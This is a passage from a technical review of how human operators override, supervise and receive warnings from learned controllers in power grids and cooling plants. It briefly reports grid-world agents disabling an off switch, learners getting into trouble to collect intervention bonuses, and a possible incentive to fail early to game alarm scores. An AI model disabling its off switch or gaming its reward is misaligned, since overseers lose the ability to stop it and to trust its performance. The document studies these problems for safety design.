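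Langlois and Everitt's experiments show a similar conflict. In one small grid world, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. In another, the agent could drink whisky, which earned a small reward but made many of its later moves random. Two algorithms left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while the other two avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Each algorithm either accounted for changes to its actions or ignored them, regardless of whether the supervisor or the whisky caused them. Langlois and Everitt note that a designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing which changes to record as altered actions and which as part of the environment.

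For an operator's override, the right choice depends on why the operator stepped in.

If a power-flow calculation predicted a limit violation, the controller should learn from the override, because the danger depends on voltages and loads that the controller can observe. The designer can penalize the rejected command for the predicted violation and add no reward or penalty for the override itself. Akter and Nazaripouya's reward for rejected actions is similar, but it also includes a fixed penalty for needing a correction.

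If the operator overrode the controller out of habit, the designer should want the controller to be indifferent to the override. Operators who like to restore the original arrangement may reverse a useful new one simply because it is unfamiliar. If the controller lost reward each time, it would stop proposing such arrangements. The algorithm should therefore record the operator's action as the one taken and add no penalty.

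The hardest case is when the operator acts on information that the controller cannot observe. Suppose the operator blocks the fast route only on days when a field crew has phoned to report a failing transformer, and that taking the route on those days would yield −50. If they make up half of all days, the fast route is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−50) = −20 without an operator. Q-learning still values it at 10, because its data include completed runs of the fast route only from the good days. This overestimate makes Q-learning dangerous here, even though it is the safely interruptible algorithm. Sarsa chooses the slow route, which is safer but gives up the benefit of the fast route on ordinary days. The proof does not cover this case, since it assumes that interruptions depend on what the learner can observe.

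In this case, the designer should add the missing information to the state, for example as a flag that the operator sets after the phone call, rather than make the controller indifferent to overrides or penalize it for them. The controller can then learn different values for the two kinds of day, although it still needs a simulated outcome for the flagged days, because the operator always steps in before the real one occurs. If nobody can encode the information, the controller should not use the fast route without an operator present. These measures depend on knowing why the operator stepped in, so the override log should record the reason.

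### States the controller rarely experiences

Operators step in before things go badly wrong, so the training data contain few examples of the dangerous states they prevent. If an operator corrects every command that would take a voltage on the feeder below 0.95 per unit, the policy never has to control the feeder at 0.93. After the overrides stop, a sudden change in load could lower the voltage to that level, and the policy would have to control it there for the first time.

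Luo, Bai and colleagues note in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) that policies that only copy recorded actions have the same gap. Reinforcement learning normally fills such gaps through trial and error, but overrides can prevent the trials. Akter and Nazaripouya's simulated records of rejected commands help with the first interval after a bad command, but they do not let the policy practise recovering from it.

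Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, found that correcting even minor mistakes by robot arms made training less efficient and left the policy too reliant on help. Under their procedure, the person completes the first three to five attempts, then lets the robot continue when it goes badly off course, until the attempt times out. If the robot goes wrong twice in the same place, the person steps in earlier on the next attempt. After five failures in a row, the person demonstrates the whole task again. Zhao and colleagues admit that people cannot follow these rules strictly in practice.

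A robot that misses a bin inside a fenced workspace does little damage, but a grid operator cannot let an overload continue to train a controller. In a simulator, however, designers could save the grid's state at every override and later start runs from those states with overrides switched off. The controller would then get the experience that the operator's cautious overrides had prevented, at no risk to the network.

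### Overrides of uneven quality

Many algorithms treat an override as a correct action that the policy should copy. The evidence on how good overrides are, and on how to handle poor ones, comes from studies with robot arms and a driving simulator, not control rooms.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, asked eight people with experience of remote control to supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks. To judge the corrections, they trained a separate policy to a high standard and used its value estimates as a reference. By that measure, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections, and 30.1% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal than before. But the reference measures how quickly the robot can finish, so a person who backs the arm away from a hazard scores worse, as would an operator who gives up some efficiency for a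 safety margin.

The timing of overrides can also bias learning. People tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, so the mistake often came earlier than the override. A method such as RLIF, which penalises the state just before a takeover, may therefore penalise the wrong one. When four people supervised training on two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the time allowed.

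Rewarding overrides can cause the opposite bias that Orseau and Armstrong warned about, in which the learner seeks interruption. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for finishing a task, plus a bonus of 0.5 for every step under human control to encourage it to try similar actions. It earns 1 for finishing without help but 2.5 for finishing after a three-step rescue, so it gets more reward by getting into trouble. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that larger bonuses made performance worse when the algorithm used an ordinary critic. Their method trains two critics. One learns only the task reward, and the other adds the bonus for the current step but takes all later value from the first. The bonus therefore raises the estimated value of the person's action without raising the value of the mistakes that led to it.

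Zhao and colleagues use consistency as a sign of quality. Their method, SiLRI, keeps the policy close to the human's actions in states where those actions vary little, and gives it more freedom where they vary a lot. In a task that involved hanging a decorative knot on a hook, SiLRI succeeded every time after an hour of training. The success rate of HG-DAgger, which only copies corrections, fell to 40% as poor interventions accumulated. However, consistent actions can still be wrong. If an operator always restores the original arrangement out of habit, SiLRI would hold the policy close to that habit.

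Another approach is to copy a person's action only if the critic rates it above the policy's own, and to copy it more strongly the larger the advantage. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested this in a driving simulator with 40 participants in *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI*. Their algorithm also gives human actions less weight as training goes on. If that weight fell by 1% per episode, only 5% would remain after 300 episodes. This would be a poor fit for a grid, where serious emergencies are rare and the most important override may therefore come late.

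Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, published in May, describe a method that has no such decay. It stores both the human's action and the rejected one, then pulls the policy towards the first and away from the second. A gate between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the pull in each state. In states where a person intervened, the target for the gate is

$$\beta_{\text{target}}(s)=\sigma\big(Q(s,a^{\text{human}})-Q(s,a^{\text{policy}})\big),$$

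where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model and $a^{\text{policy}}$ is what the policy would do now. Elsewhere, training pushes the gate towards zero. The table gives the success rates of a real robot arm after training, without human help. In the last column, people had moved the arm away from danger during training without steering it towards the goal.

| Method | Use of overrides | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag | Sandbag, coarse overrides |
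|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies them | 64% | 26% | 12% | – |
| HIL-SERL | Adds them to the replay buffer | 98% | 36% | 16% | – |
| SiLRI | Copies them where they are consistent | 100% | 46% | 66% | 30% |
| OHP-RL | Prefers them to the rejected action, with a gate | 100% | 70% | 68% | 52% |

The last column is the most relevant to control rooms, because an operator in a hurry will often make the system safe without doing what is best for the hours ahead. Coarse overrides lowered OHP-RL's score by 16 points and SiLRI's by 36, so they seem to do less harm when the controller learns to prefer the human's action to the rejected one than when it learns to copy the human. However, the tests measured task success, not how often the arm broke a safety limit.

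The gate's comparison of action quality may matter less than its formula suggests. If the critic rates the human's action at 0.9 and the policy's at 0.4, the target weight on the human's action is 0.62. If the policy improves to 0.95, the target falls only to 0.49, so the slightly worse human action still gets substantial weight. On the bell task, a version with a constant target of 0.5 in the states where people had intervened also succeeded every time, though it was slower. A version with a weight of 0.5 in every state succeeded 76% of the time. On this easy task, much of the benefit seems to come from limiting the guidance to states where people intervened.

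Wu's and Mo's methods both rely on the critic to evaluate the human's actions, which is a weakness in the states where operators step in to prevent failure. A robot can drop a sandbag many times, so its critic learns the value of failure from experience. On a grid where operators prevent nearly every failure, the critic has to estimate the value of a blocked command without data on its outcome, and if the estimate is too high, the correction gets too little weight. A power-flow simulation can replace the estimate when the danger is exceeding a voltage or line limit, but not when the operator knew something that the grid model leaves out.

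## Warnings between controller and operator

The overrides described so far depend on the operator noticing trouble in time. If a controller could predict its own failures, it could warn the operator, who would then not have to watch it constantly. Such warnings are useful only if they come early enough to act on and rarely enough for the operator to take them seriously. Operators can also warn the controller, for example that a crew will take a line out of service at noon.

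### A budget for alarms

The French grid operator RTE built both conditions into a 2021 competition, which Marot, Donnot and colleagues describe in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021). Each entrant's controller ran a simulated 36-substation grid for 24 separate weeks, in five-minute steps. About once a day, a simulated opponent disconnected one of ten lines for two to eight hours, and it chose heavily loaded lines more often. The controller could switch lines, change generation, and raise an alarm for one of three areas of the grid. Alarms counted for 30% of the final score and operating cost for the other 70%.

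An attention budget $\alpha_t$ limits how often the controller can call on the operator:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\alpha_t-1 & \text{if the controller raises an alarm},\\ \min(3,\;\alpha_t+1.5/288) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A day has 288 steps, so the budget recovers by 1.5 a day, up to a maximum of 3. The controller cannot raise an alarm when less than 1 is left. If it starts with a full budget and raises alarms at 8:00, 8:15 and 8:30 a.m., it cannot raise another until shortly after midnight.

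An alarm is valid if it comes between 10 and 60 minutes before the grid collapses. The ideal is 35 minutes, which Marot and colleagues chose to give an operator time for a proper study. A week without a collapse earns 100 points, and a week that ends in a collapse without a valid alarm earns −200. If there was a valid alarm, and its timing was $e$ minutes away from the ideal, the score is

$$\bar S=100\left[1-\Big(\frac{e}{25}\Big)^2\right]\times F_{\text{area}},$$

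where $F_{\text{area}}$ is 1 if the alarm named the area where the failure began and 0.67 if it did not. With several valid alarms, the best one counts.

The formula printed in the paper does not square the error, but the published results fit a version that does. For an alarm 45 minutes ahead that named the wrong area, $e$ is 10 and the squared version gives 100 × 0.84 × 0.67 = 56, which matches the published result, while the printed formula would give 40. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, which defines a related reward for training, also squares the error, although it halves the points for a wrong area.

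These rules create two odd incentives. A needless alarm only uses up budget, so a controller can raise about ten a week without losing a point. And if a controller has raised an alarm and is bound to fail eventually, it scores better by failing within the hour than by failing later without a valid alarm. Marot and colleagues looked for controllers that failed early on purpose and found none.

No human operator responded to these alarms. The competition represented the operator only as the number $\alpha_t$, and after an alarm the controller continued alone until the week ended or the grid collapsed. The results are therefore evidence about whether controllers can foresee their own failures, but the competition did not test whether a person could prevent a blackout with 35 minutes' notice.

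### What the best entries did with their alarms

The competition attracted 100 participants. The two best entries kept the grid running equally often, but they used their alarms differently.

| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks survived | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Average budget left | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
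| Alarm score | 51.9 | 31.2 |

The runner-up raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded, with at least five steps between alarms. It also had a learned model that estimated how appropriate an alarm was at each moment and could trigger one when the estimate exceeded 70%, which improved its alarm score by a few points in validation. The winner first looked for actions that would relieve the overload. A neural network predicted the effects of sequences of up to four actions, and a simulation checked the most promising ones. The winner raised an alarm only if none of these worked, which saved budget because many overloads can be fixed.

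One week illustrates the difference. On a January evening, the runner-up's controller used up its alarm budget and sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the collapse, too early to count. It then made a long series of switching actions that took the grid far from its usual arrangement. The winner's controller got through the same evening with four actions. It failed near the end of that week but still had enough budget for a valid alarm.

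Running out of alarm budget sometimes improved the timing of alarms. In two other weeks, both controllers sent their last alarm at nearly the ideal time, and Marot and colleagues suspect that the controllers would have sent more if the budget had allowed it. A good alarm score can therefore come partly from the limit on alarms rather than from foresight.

In six of the seven failures without a valid alarm, the best alarm came ten minutes before the collapse, just too late to count. Many of these collapses followed the sudden loss of a high-voltage line. Overloaded lines soon disconnect automatically, so a controller that raises an alarm only after an overload will often be too late. To give 35 minutes' notice, it would have to detect, before the next outage, that the grid could not withstand it.

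The controllers were worse at locating the problem. Judging by the scores, only one of the nine valid alarms earned full marks for the area. RTE's training reward gives no location credit to an alarm that covers more than one area. If the competition used the same rule, some of the other eight alarms may have included the right area but been too broad. Either way, an operator would have had to search most of the grid.

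Most alarms were not followed by a collapse. The winner's controller ran for about 132 simulated days at 0.63 alarms a day, so it raised roughly 80 alarms for eight failures. Some of these alarms may have marked real danger that the controller then escaped, and four or five alarms a week seems manageable for an operator. But this grid collapsed about every 17 days, even under the winning controller. On a real grid, where collapses are extremely rare, alarms from the same rule would almost never be right. The competition did not test whether operators would still take them seriously.

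Marot and colleagues conclude that neither controller was trustworthy enough yet, mainly because its alarms were not selective about time and place.

### Why an alarm has to fit its controller

An alarm has to predict when a particular controller will fail, which is different from detecting stress on the grid. Marot and colleagues demonstrated this by attaching the same simple alarm rules to two controllers, a passive one that never acted and an active one that ran many simulations to choose corrective actions. Both controllers failed in all 24 monthly scenarios, so the alarm rules had 24 collapses to predict for each.

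The first rule raises an alarm if a line is out of service and another is overloaded. The second rule looks ahead by simulating the loss of each line the opponent could attack. It raises an alarm if the predicted loading exceeds a threshold and there has been no recent alarm.

| Alarm rule | Passive controller | Active controller |
|---|---|---|
| Line out and overload present | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
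| The same, plus simulated line losses | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

With the passive controller, an overload during an outage nearly always leads to collapse because nobody acts to relieve it, so the rule predicts failures fairly well. The active controller relieves many of the same overloads. The alarms they trigger are then unnecessary and may use up the budget before a real failure approaches. The active controller's remaining failures are also harder to predict, since it has already prevented the simple ones.

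The simulated line losses added seven valid alarms for the passive controller and three for the active one. A simulation that only removes a line shows exactly what a passive controller would face, but for an active controller it would also have to include the actions the controller would take after the outage. The winner's search did part of this for overloads that had already appeared, as did the third-placed entry. According to van der Sar and colleagues, that entry used a tree search like AlphaZero's and took its alarms from the same look-ahead. Its alarm score of 29.6 was close to the runner-up's.

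The share of failures with a valid alarm is therefore misleading by itself. A do-nothing controller with the better alarm rule gave warning of 88% of its collapses, compared with 63% for the competition's winner. The comparison isn't exact, since one test used months and the other weeks, but nobody would prefer the passive controller. Retraining a policy also changes where it fails, so an alarm rule that suited the old policy may not suit the new one.

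### From alarms to alerts

The 2023 competition, which RTE ran with the Île-de-France region, required a different kind of warning. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by the participating company Artelys, explains that controllers had to raise an alert when they predicted that they might not cope with a line failure in the next hour. The controller only has to assess what would follow a random outage, and no longer has to predict when one will happen. This resembles the control room's routine check for the loss of one element, but the alert also depends on how well the controller would respond.

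RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives a version of this rule for training, without an attention budget. Each time the opponent disconnects a line, the reward depends on whether the controller had raised an alert for that line just beforehand and whether the grid survived the next hour.

| Outcome after the line is lost | Alert for that line | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Grid survives the hour | −1 | +1 |
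| Grid collapses within the hour | +2 | −10 |

If $q$ is the probability that losing the line leads to a collapse, an alert earns $2q-(1-q)=3q-1$ on average, and silence earns $-10q+(1-q)=1-11q$. The alert is better when

$$3q-1>1-11q,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q>\tfrac{1}{7}\approx 14\%.$$

At a 20% risk, the expected reward is −0.4 for an alert and −1.2 for silence. At a 5% risk, it is −0.85 for an alert and +0.45 for silence. The designer can therefore set how cautious the warnings are by changing four numbers, which is easier to reason about than a budget. An operator who could tolerate more alerts might ask for a threshold of 5%.

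For a single outage, the values above reward a collapse after an alert more than survival without one. This may do little harm in practice, because a collapse also ends the run and forfeits later rewards. Still, it would be safer to make survival without an alert the best outcome, as the 2021 rules did. A needless alert also carries no penalty if the line never fails, since the rule checks alerts only for lines that the opponent attacks. These are default values for training, and the competition itself may have used others.

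Alerts made up a quarter of the 2023 score. RTE (2023) sets the weights at 60% for operation, 25% for alerts and 15% for the use of renewable energy. Artelys reports these results for the top three entries on a 118-substation grid:

| Entry | Overall | Operation | Renewables | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 |
| Second | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 |
| Third | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

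The alerts decided first place. Without them, and with the other two weights kept in proportion, the second entry would have scored 69.2 and Artelys 66.2. Since the two were almost equal in operation, Artelys's lead in the alert score probably came from better alerts and not from surviving more outages. (Van der Sar and colleagues give a different ranking, with the team La Javaness first and Artelys second.)

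It is hard to tell from these scores how good the alerts were because, unlike the 2021 results, they don't include the number of collapses that had a warning or the number of needless alerts. Artelys says that its controller warns operators before it fails, but a controller could score 61 and still fail many times without a warning. The competition also had a track in which controllers moved from a simple simulator to a more realistic one. Artelys's score for operation and renewables fell from 66.2 to 61.7 after the move and rose to 63.3 with retraining. That track did not include alerts, although a change of simulator could make a controller's estimate of its own limits wrong.

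The newest competition, held in 2026, dropped warnings from the score. According to Krame Kadurha and colleagues, operation counts for 80% and low-carbon energy for 20%. Their controller failed in 19 weeks of the final test, and warning of those failures would not have raised its score. It could have supplied a basic alarm, because it already detects when a dangerous loading is coming and none of its candidate actions improves on doing nothing. But it looks only ten minutes ahead, so the alarm would have come too late under the 2021 rules.

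Interest in the idea continues. A presentation by AI4REALNET (2026), the European project the competition is named after, lists an alarm function and an operator interface among the parts of its grid assistant.

### Warnings learned from flagged failures

The competition's warnings come from rules, searches and rewards that engineers designed. Another approach is to have people flag when a controller's behaviour becomes unsafe and to learn the warning from those flags. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) do this for small drones in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, with a mathematical limit on how many failures the warning can miss. They did not test it on infrastructure, but little in the method is specific to drones.

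A person watches simulated runs of a finished policy and stops any run that looks unsafe. The method stores the state at which each run was stopped. While the policy is in use, a program sends a warning if the current state is within a threshold distance $r$ of any stored state.

The stored failures also determine the threshold. Suppose there are $N$ of them. For each one, the program finds the distance to its nearest neighbour among the others, then sorts these distances from smallest to largest. If the user will accept missing a share $\epsilon$ of failures, $r$ is the $k$-th smallest distance, where

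$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up.

This works because the next failure, if it comes from the same source as the $N$ earlier ones, is equally likely to have any rank among the $N+1$ failures, from most to least typical. The chance that it is more unusual than all $N$ earlier ones is therefore at most about $1/(N+1)$. Feldman and colleagues prove that the threshold keeps the average miss rate at or below $\epsilon$ for any distribution of failures and any measure of distance the program uses.

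Since $k$ cannot be larger than $N$, the bound requires

$$\epsilon\ge\frac{1}{N+1}.$$

A 5% bound needs at least 19 flagged failures, because 1/(19+1) = 0.05. A 10% bound needs at least 9, and a 1% bound needs at least 99.

An operator can collect 19 flags quickly if the policy is bad. One of the drone policies crashed in 52% of its flights, so a person would see 19 crashes in about 37 flights. If a grid controller fails on one simulated day in a hundred, the operator would have to go through about 1,900 days. The better the controller, the longer it takes to collect failures, as happened with the Blocker in the Atari games. A program can find the runs that end in a blackout, which leaves the operator to flag the ones that look unsafe for other reasons. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller failed to complete 19 of 208 simulated weeks, which would be just enough failures for a 5% bound.

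If a controller failed in 9% of weeks, as that one did, a 5% miss rate would mean a failure without warning in about 0.5% of weeks, or roughly once every four years.

The guarantee does not cover false alarms. With 19 failures, $k$ is 19 and the threshold equals the largest distance, so a single failure far from all the others could make the threshold so wide that the warning is on almost all the time. With 39 failures, $k$ is 38, so the threshold is the second-largest distance and one outlier no longer sets it. Feldman and colleagues reduce false alarms further by also storing safe states and subtracting the distance to the nearest one. The choice of distance measure also matters, because a grid state contains thousands of measurements, most of them irrelevant to a particular failure, and a measure that weights them all equally would probably work badly.

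The method worked in simulation as the theory predicts. With 25 recorded crashes and a tolerated miss rate of 20%, none of 50 test flights crashed without a warning. In a second test, one of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights in which a drone used camera images to fly through a gate, and stopped the 45 that seemed likely to miss. Over 20 random splits of these flights, the average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit for every way of comparing images. A standard classifier, a random forest weighted to balance safe and unsafe cases, did about as well in the first test, so the method's main advantages are its guarantee and its simplicity.

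### What the 5% bound leaves open

The 5% bound holds only on average over many possible sets of flagged failures, so a control room with an unlucky set can have a miss rate well above 5%. In a closely related version of the method, which sets aside separate data to choose the threshold, using 19 failures leaves a 14% chance that the true miss rate is above 10%.

The bound also doesn't guarantee any advance notice, because a warning counts as successful even if it comes at the moment when the person would have stopped the run. Feldman and colleagues suggest marking an earlier state as the unsafe one. To give an operator 35 minutes' notice on a grid with five-minute steps, one would store the state seven steps before each failure. This would probably cause more false alarms, because a grid 35 minutes before a collapse may look much like a grid on an ordinary busy afternoon.

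The guaranteed limit on misses also depends on future failures resembling past ones. When Feldman and colleagues left one type of crash out of the stored failures, the miss rate rose steadily as that type became more common in testing. When a quarter of the stored failures were of that type, the miss rate stayed close to 5% whatever the mix in testing. By their formula, if a tenth of the failures in service are of a kind that nobody has flagged, the guaranteed limit with 19 stored failures rises from 5% to about 23%. This is the main weakness for critical infrastructure, because the failures that operators fear most are often ones that have not happened before.

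Changing the policy has a similar effect. Feldman and colleagues tried to make the drone safer by forbidding it to enter the region that triggers warnings. Crashes fell only from 52% to 32%, and the remaining crashes shifted to the corners of the obstacles, where the warning had no examples. Leaving the policy alone until a warning came, then switching to a backup that steered towards earlier safe flights, cut crashes to 14%. A controller that keeps learning in service changes its policy continually, so its warnings would need new flags after every substantial update.

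Different operators may flag different things. Feldman and colleagues propose calibrating a separate warning for each operator and checking how many of the other's flags it covers. If each warning covers about as many as it should, the flags can be pooled. If not, the system can keep both warnings and alert when either is triggered. This keeps the more cautious operator's warnings but also gives everyone that operator's false alarms.

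### Warnings from the operator to the controller

Operators often learn of trouble before the measurements change, from maintenance plans, weather reports and phone calls. A controller can use such a warning only if someone turns it into an input or a limit. If it is an input, it becomes another number in the state, and a learned policy has to learn from experience how to respond to it. A limit takes effect immediately, even the first time, but covers only the consequences its designer thought of.

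The clearest documented case is the planned outage, and the 2026 controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues treats it in both ways. As an input, the controller receives the number of steps until each line's next scheduled outage. When an outage is close, a standard approximation predicts where the line's power will go:

$$f_\ell^{(e)}=f_\ell+L_{\ell,e}\,f_e .$$

Here $f_e$ is the power on the line that will go out, $f_\ell$ is the power on another line, and $L_{\ell,e}$ is the share of $f_e$ that will move to that other line. Suppose the crew will take a line out at noon. The line carries 60 MW, and half of that will move to a neighbouring line that already carries 80 MW and has a limit of 100 MW. The neighbour's predicted flow is 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 110 MW. The controller then adds a constraint to its calculation of generator and battery output so that both the present flow and the predicted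 flow after the outage should stay below 100 MW.

The warning tightens the limit on the neighbouring line before anything has happened. At the present flow on the outgoing line, the neighbouring line may carry only 70 MW instead of 100 MW. The controller can also meet the limit by reducing the flow on the outgoing line. However, the new limit is soft and has a lower priority than keeping wind and solar output.

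This calculation runs only when some line is already above a target loading, so it would miss an outage that threatens a lightly loaded grid. A separate check for scheduled outages covers that case. The controller completed fewer weeks when the researchers removed this check, which is decent evidence that advance notice helps this controller. But the controller has no learned decision rule, so the result does not show that a policy trained by reinforcement learning would use the same notice equally well.

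The warnings came from the simulator's timetable, which is always correct and complete, rather than from a person. Real notices can name the wrong line or arrive late, and crews may finish early. A controller trained only on perfect timetables has had no opportunity to learn how to handle mistakes in them.

Storms are harder to express than planned outages. The 2026 competition gives the controller exact times for scheduled outages but no notice of the opponent's attacks, which follow a hidden schedule. A storm warning falls between the two, because it identifies lines that are more likely to fail over some hours but not which of them will fail, if any. The competition has no message of this kind, so its results don't show how well a controller would use one.

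Controllers in the competition also cannot ask for a scheduled outage to be postponed, so they have to cope with it as planned. In a real control room, an operator who sees that an outage would overload a neighbouring line can phone the crew and ask them to wait.

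## Approval, override and fallback in live operation

When a learned controller runs real equipment, operators must be able to refuse its commands and take over, and something else must run the plant when they do. The most detailed evidence on how to arrange this comes from cooling, where learned controllers have run plants for months.

### Three stages of handing over control

Operators can hand over control to a learned controller in three stages. In the logging stage, the controller receives live measurements and records what it would do, while the existing control system runs the plant. In the recommending stage, the controller proposes actions and an operator carries out the ones they judge to be good. In the supervised stage, the controller sends commands directly to the equipment and the operator steps in when necessary.

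| Stage | If nobody reacts | Who can stop a bad command | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Nothing reaches the plant | Nobody needs to | – |
| Recommending | The proposal lapses | The operator, by not carrying it out | Before it takes effect |
| Supervised control | The command takes effect | Automatic checks, or the operator | Checks can act beforehand; the operator usually acts only after noticing a problem |

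The biggest change in safety comes with supervised control, because the controller's commands take effect unless the operator intervenes. Supervised control is therefore dangerous when the operator is distracted, whereas a system that only recommends actions just becomes useless. If the controller acts every five minutes and the operator takes 12 minutes to notice a problem, two more commands take effect in the meantime.

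How much delay is acceptable depends on the plant. Suppose the air reaching the servers is at 23°C, the limit is 25°C, and a bad command would eventually take it to 30°C. In a simple model where the temperature approaches its final level with a time constant $\tau$, it reaches the limit after

$$t=\tau\ln\frac{30-23}{30-25}\approx 0.34\,\tau .$$

If $\tau$ is 30 minutes, the operator has about ten minutes to intervene. When a capacitor command causes an overvoltage, the operator has no such window, so only an automatic check can stop the command in time.

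Logging is the safest stage but the least informative, because it cannot show how the plant would have responded to the proposals. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem with historical data from two buildings. The existing controller followed fixed rules and often repeated the same settings. Neural networks trained on its records therefore learned to predict the recorded energy use well while largely ignoring the settings, which made them useless for choosing between actions.

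The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts and past data suggested. For example, two chillers use more energy than one when the building needs little cooling, and less when it needs a lot. The team collected a few dozen such relationships, and a new model's average error on them became the main test of whether to deploy it.

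### From advice to direct control at Google

Google began in 2016 with a system that recommended cooling settings for its data centres. Operators checked the recommendations and carried them out themselves. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that operators learned some better practices from the system, such as spreading the load over more equipment. But the operators also found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the savings were possible without the manual work.

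Approving every action is hard to sustain. The system that followed in 2018 acts every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If an operator spent two minutes reviewing each action, the reviews would take more than nine hours a day.

In the 2018 system, software in the cloud reads thousands of sensors, predicts how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and sends the best permitted action to the data centre. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms.

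| Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Removes actions the system is not confident about |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action against operators' limits in the cloud, then against the local control system's own limits |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software and the plant in contact |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for broken safety limits |
| Automatic failover | Moves the plant to a neutral state if the system breaks a limit |
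| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Rules as backup | Returns the plant to conventional on-site control |
| Human override | Lets operators leave AI control at any time, with priority over any AI action |

The local check can reject a harmful command even if the cloud software is faulty. It adds less protection against a hazard that nobody thought of, since both lists of limits may omit it. Failover starts after the system has broken a limit, so it shortens a violation but doesn't prevent it. Prevention depends on the earlier checks, or on a failover threshold set some way inside the true limit.

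Energy use per unit of cooling was reportedly 12% lower when direct control began and about 30% lower nine months later. Google had kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range. These figures compare the plants with their own past performance, so weather or equipment changes may account for some of the gain. Gamble and Gao call the system safe and dependable but give no figures for broken limits, failovers or overrides.

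*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that Lazic and colleagues later criticised Google's claim that the 2016 recommendations cut cooling energy by 40%, because it lacked peer review and reproducibility. They achieved a better-documented 17.9% cut in cooling costs at Google's data centres with model predictive control, which uses a model of the plant to plan a sequence of actions, carries out the first and then plans again.

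### Whether Google's system counts as reinforcement learning

Sources disagree on whether Google's data-centre cooling system is a confirmed case of reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues' review lists it as an example of safe reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues, whose team included DeepMind and Google staff, describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, declines to count the Google system as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public primary source shows that it was not predictive control. This is not entirely consistent with Rawat's statement in the same discussion that Luo's work builds on "earlier reinforcement learning" at Google.

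In reinforcement learning of this kind, the neural networks estimate $Q$, the long-run result of taking an action now and following the policy afterwards, whereas in predictive control they would model the plant, and a separate calculation would plan the actions. Gamble and Gao write only that the networks predict how combinations of actions will affect future energy use, which fits either description.

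All eight safety mechanisms would work with either kind of controller, so it matters little to operators which kind was used. It matters more to researchers who cite the 30% saving as a success of reinforcement learning. The two building trials are better evidence of such success, and they also show in detail how limits set by people entered the controller.

### Writing down what facility managers know

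Luo and colleagues' controller, BCOOLER, ran two plants that chill water for air conditioning. One served several university buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The existing controller at both was a set of fixed rules from the building-equipment company Trane.

Every five minutes, BCOOLER chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers in use. The facility managers' requirements took two forms. There were 59 limits on the settings themselves, such as a maximum for a chiller's temperature setpoint. BCOOLER never considered a setting that broke one of these, so they always held. Another 24 limits applied to measurements that the settings only influence, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant. To respect these, the controller had to predict what each action would do:

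1. It generated up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that respected all 59 limits.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and the highest or lowest value each limited measurement would reach, normally over the next 15 minutes.
3. It discarded every combination that came too close to one of the 24 limits.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the networks disagreed.

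The safety margin in the third step comes from that disagreement. If $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions, $\sigma$ their standard deviation and $u$ an upper limit, an action stays on the list only if

$$\mu+\alpha\sigma\le u .$$

Luo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F. An action with an average prediction of 44.2°F and a standard deviation of 0.5°F passes, because the two add up to 44.7°F. An action with an average prediction of 44.6°F and a standard deviation of 0.6°F fails, because the sum is 45.2°F, even though the average prediction is within the limit.

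The margin is fairly small. If prediction errors followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, an action that barely passed would break the limit about 16% of the time. The standard deviation also measures only how much the networks disagree, and ten networks trained on the same records can all be wrong in the same way, especially in conditions the records don't cover.

BCOOLER also experimented on the live plant. In 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day, it picked at random from the remaining actions, favouring those that looked promising or uncertain. These experiments had to stay within the same limits, so the managers' rules also determined how far the controller could explore.

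Writing the rules down was the hard part because facility managers could easily say whether a given situation was unacceptable but had never needed to list every such situation in advance. One temperature limit depended on six other values, some measured and some set by the manager. Some rules conflicted and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. The researchers also found several times that the old controller had taken actions the new rules forbade.

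The team and Trane relaxed some of these limits. Relaxing a limit is reasonable where the old controller had long run safely outside it. But it is also a safety decision made under pressure to save energy, so the people responsible for the plant should have the final say.

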